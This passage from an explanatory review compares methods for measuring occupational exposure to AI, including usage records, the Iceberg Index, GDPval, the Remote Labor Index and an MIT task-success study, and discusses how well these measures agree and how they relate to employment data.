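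- They count only work-related use, both in Claude's own app and by other companies' software.
- They include a task only if the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues say that AI could speed it up.
- They give more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude than to tasks they work on together with it.

O*NET lists preparing project status reports, a task almost identical to the status presentation. Singulariki, a small website that combines public data sets, shows how people used Claude for it. In 48% of the matched conversations, the user and Claude went back and forth, and in 41% the user gave an instruction and Claude produced a finished result. The data do not show whether the report was accurate, whether the customer accepted it, or whether the user was a project manager. A business student writing a practice report would presumably be counted in the same way.

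In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers used conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and separated what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. If a manager asks Copilot how to explain a three-week delay to a customer, the manager's goal is to present information, but Copilot's action is to give advice. This helps distinguish work that people might hand over to AI from work they do with its help.

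The Microsoft team matched the conversations to 332 broader work activities instead of individual tasks, so a status presentation would be grouped with similar work in other occupations. Their measure also includes how often Copilot succeeded and how much of the activity it covered, but language models judge both.

Singulariki's *Project Management Specialists* puts the occupation at the 95th percentile on the broad measure by Eloundou and colleagues, but at the 63rd on Microsoft's. Both figures could be right, because project managers may have many tasks that suitable software could speed up, while fewer people currently use Copilot successfully for that work.

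Usage records have the advantage of coming from real behaviour, and companies can update them every few months. But missing use is hard to interpret. People may not use Claude for a task because it does the task badly, because their employer forbids it, or because they use ChatGPT instead.

The users of one product may also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared measures from AI platforms with employment across 22 occupational groups, and none of the measures had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the number of workers. An average over conversations is therefore a poor guide to the average worker, though some mismatch is natural because programmers use AI more than cleaners.

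### Matching skills with AI tools

The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory released in 2025, measures exposure in wages. It is separate from the MIT FutureTech study. The researchers described occupations using more than 32,000 skills and matched these with the abilities of thousands of existing AI tools. They then calculated what share of wages employers pay for the skills that overlap. The US share was 11.7%, compared with 2.2% for the computing and technology jobs where AI use is most visible.

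For example, Singulariki lists 1,006,160 employed project management specialists with median pay of $100,750, so their wages total roughly $101 billion if the median is close to the average. If AI tools covered skills worth a hypothetical 15% of the job's value, the occupation would add about $15 billion to the exposed total.

Skill matching would represent the status presentation by skills such as reporting and using presentation software. But a tool can match these skills and still produce a misleading presentation. The hard part of the MIT scenario is explaining two conflicting progress figures, and skill matching can't show whether a tool would notice the conflict or handle it sensibly.

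An index in dollars weights each occupation, large or small, in proportion to its pay, so a state government can use it to see where exposed wages are concentrated. The MIT success rate can't be used for this because it isn't weighted by wages or employment.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* is the closest relative of the MIT study, because people with experience of the job judge what a model produced. OpenAI built it in these steps:

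1. It selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.
2. Within them, it chose 44 high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital.
3. It recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average), who had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.
4. These professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product for each.
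5. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average.
6. For 220 of the tasks, an expert compared the work of models and professionals without labels and ranked it.

The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Many come with reference files, up to 38 for a single task, and a model may have to produce a spreadsheet, a design file or a slide deck. In the MIT study, the models received about 150 words and replied with at most 700.

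GDPval covers project management specialists, so the status presentation would fit well. A professional might supply an export from the project-tracking software, a budget spreadsheet and the deck they made at the time. The model would have to find the conflicting progress figures in the files and build its own deck. An expert would then compare the two decks and pick the better one or call it a tie.

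This would reveal weaknesses that don't show in a text answer. GPT-5 initially made serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. OpenAI reduced this to 64% with a prompt that told the model to check its layouts and some improvements to its tools. A worker in the MIT study would have seen only headings and text on a web page, and might have given the same content a high score.

OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts. That makes it useful for quick tests, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. Each model produced three answers per task and three people graded each answer, so GDPval has nine judgements of each model on each task, where the MIT study normally has one. GDPval's comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok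 sometimes referred to itself by name.

Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model on 220 tasks, with nine judgements per task, takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Grading all 41 MIT models this way would take more than 80,000 hours and still cover only five tasks in each of 44 occupations.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original 2025 results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The top model in updated results reached roughly 74%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard lists wins alone and wins plus ties separately, so it matters which figure an article quotes.

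The most recent scores, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, use a different scale. They are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. These three are almost level, since a ten-point lead means that Claude's work should beat Kimi's only about 51% of the time. An Elo score alone does not show how often a model matches a professional.

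GDPval's tasks are self-contained, like the MIT scenarios, and the model cannot ask questions. OpenAI found that models performed worse with less context, which suggests that both tests overstate how well models would perform with the vague instructions people often receive at work.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. An agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the whole project. People then compared the result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

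The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably at publication, and the failure rate was still above 95% in the April 2026 announcement. Models have improved so much since then that the later figure is probably out of date too.

Agreement between raters is hard to interpret in this test because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so a high agreement rate would not show that raters could tell good work from bad. Their ability to do so will be easier to judge once agents succeed more often.

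The status presentation probably wouldn't appear in the index, because it belongs to a larger project in which the manager already knows the team and the customer. If a client hired a freelancer to make the presentation from a folder of files, its result in the index would be a single accept or reject. A presentation with good text but two broken slides might get a 6 from an MIT worker and would probably count as a failure in the index.

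### Why the tests of finished work give such different results

Both the MIT study and GDPval tested Claude Opus 4.1, so their results can be roughly compared. The MIT equation predicts a 67% success rate on a seven-hour task for a frontier model released in August 2025. Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time on GDPval, whose tasks take about seven hours on average.

Part of this 19-point gap comes from the different standards used for grading. Workers in the MIT study judged whether a manager could use the answer without edits, while GDPval's graders compared it with an experienced professional's work. Raising the MIT threshold from 7 to 8 lowers the overall success rate by about ten points, roughly half the gap. The files, the slide layouts and GDPval's more experienced graders could account for the rest.

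The 2.5% in the Remote Labor Index is much lower than the MIT figure mainly because the agents had to finish entire projects, many in fields such as design and video where text is only a small part of the product. The lower result therefore doesn't show that the MIT figure is too high.

### How well the measures agree

Researchers have compared many of the exposure and usage measures since 2025. The correlations range from weak to very strong:

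| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | 0.91–0.92 |
| The same, without physical tasks | 0.38–0.43 |
| Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's observed exposure (756 occupation groups) | 0.64 |
| A statistically corrected exposure score, and AI use reported by workers (333 occupations) | 0.22 |

The first two rows are the most informative. The score in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* estimates how easily AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It appears to agree almost perfectly with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but most of that agreement disappears without physical tasks. Both measures make the easy distinction between bricklaying, which they rate low, and report-writing, which they rate high, but they agree much less about which kinds of desk work are most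 exposed. Correlations usually shrink when the range of tasks is narrower, but rarely by this much if two measures capture the same thing.

The MIT researchers removed most physical work before testing, which left the tasks on which exposure scores agree least. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace worker ratings with those scores.

Mouchel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's measure of AI use, but this is partly built in, because Anthropic's measure excludes tasks that the ratings mark as unexposed. Workers' own reports are a better test. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compared the ratings with a 2024 survey of workers and found a correlation of 0.22, or 0.28 by rank, which is a real but weak relationship.

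The BLS categories also have overlapping sources. Three of the five measures they combine depend on the rubric by Eloundou and colleagues. One is their original set of ratings, another applies the same rubric using GPT-3.5, and the third, Anthropic's measure, uses the original ratings as a filter. An error in the rubric could affect all three, so combining the five measures may improve reliability less than it would if they were independent.

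Newer models also give conflicting estimates. According to *AI Exposure Scores*, Yin and colleagues reapplied the 2023 rubric with three recent models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix physical and mental work.

In the MIT study, success rates tended to be lower in job families with higher exposure. Across the eight families compared earlier, the rank correlation between the share of tasks that passed the GPT-4 screen and the success rate on those tasks is −0.88. The two measures can't substitute for each other, because an exposure score measures how much of a job AI might affect, while a success rate measures how well models do on the part that researchers tested.

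### What happens when researchers add employment data

If exposure scores identified the jobs that AI is taking over, employment in those jobs should have fallen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some studies find that it has. *AI Exposure Scores* describes work by Dominski and Lee, who compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. A ten-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and slightly shorter working hours.

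The pandemic makes such results hard to trust. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* also links higher exposure to lower employment after 2022, but only when the data include 2020 and 2021. Highly exposed occupations grew unusually fast in those years as office work moved online, so a return to normal looks like job losses. Without the pandemic years, the estimated effect is 0.042 (standard error 0.114), which is indistinguishable from zero. Dominski and Lee measure from just after that boom, so part of the decline they found may have the same cause.

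Local evidence has a similar weakness. The NYC Comptroller found that the few occupations with growing employment in the New York area all have low shares of Claude use, and that some with high shares had not returned to pre-pandemic employment. AI could explain this pattern, but so could remote work and a weak market for office jobs.

Links with official forecasts are no stronger. In *Who Uses AI?*, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had projected 2024–34 growth that was 0.70 lower. Reweighting the data to match the workforce shrank the difference to 0.38, so almost half of the original relationship came from who uses the AI platforms. A projection is itself a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't show that AI has reduced employment.

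Combining exposure scores seems to improve predictions of unemployment risk. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that Frank and colleagues found no single score that predicted this risk well, but a combination of five frameworks explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. The combination added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. This doesn't establish that AI caused the unemployment.

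*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that exposure measures designed specifically for AI correlate with wages at 0.27 to 0.54. Any comparison between more and less exposed jobs is therefore partly a comparison between higher-paid and lower-paid jobs, which also differ in many other ways, including how easily people can work from home and how the jobs fare in a recession.

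No one has yet tested the MIT success rates against employment in a comparable way. Such a test would face the same difficulties and would also have fewer ratings for each occupation.

### Choosing between the methods

A government that needs a rough ranking of every occupation should probably start with rubric ratings, ideally from several models and checked by people who know the jobs. Usage records are better for finding out where workers already use AI. An employer deciding whether to have AI produce a particular kind of document needs a test of finished work. GDPval is more convincing than the MIT study in the occupations it covers, because its graders compare real products. The MIT study is the better source for the many occupations GDPval leaves out, if a written answer fairly represents the task.

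| Method | Unit | Who judges | What they judge | Breadth | Realism | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric ratings | O*NET task | Annotators and GPT-4 | Time a model could save | Nearly all occupations | Low, since no model does the task | Guesses about unfamiliar jobs |
| Benchmark-based exposure | Occupation | Survey respondents and researchers | Links between AI and human abilities | Nearly all occupations | Low | Errors at each link |
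| Usage records | Conversation | Language models | What people use AI for | Many occupations, unevenly | High for use, low for quality | Users of one company's product |
| Iceberg Index | Skill, weighted by wages | Researchers matching skills with tools | Overlap between tools and skills | Nearly all occupations | Low | Treats overlap as ability |
| GDPval | Finished piece of work | Several experienced professionals | Model's work against a person's | 44 occupations | High, but with complete instructions | Favours digital, well-defined work |
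| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project | Evaluators | Whether a client would accept it | 240 projects | Very high for freelance work | Leaves out work inside organisations |
| MIT study | Written answer | Usually one worker | Whether a manager could use it unedited | 6,648 tasks in 22 job families | Moderate | One person's opinion of a self-contained case |
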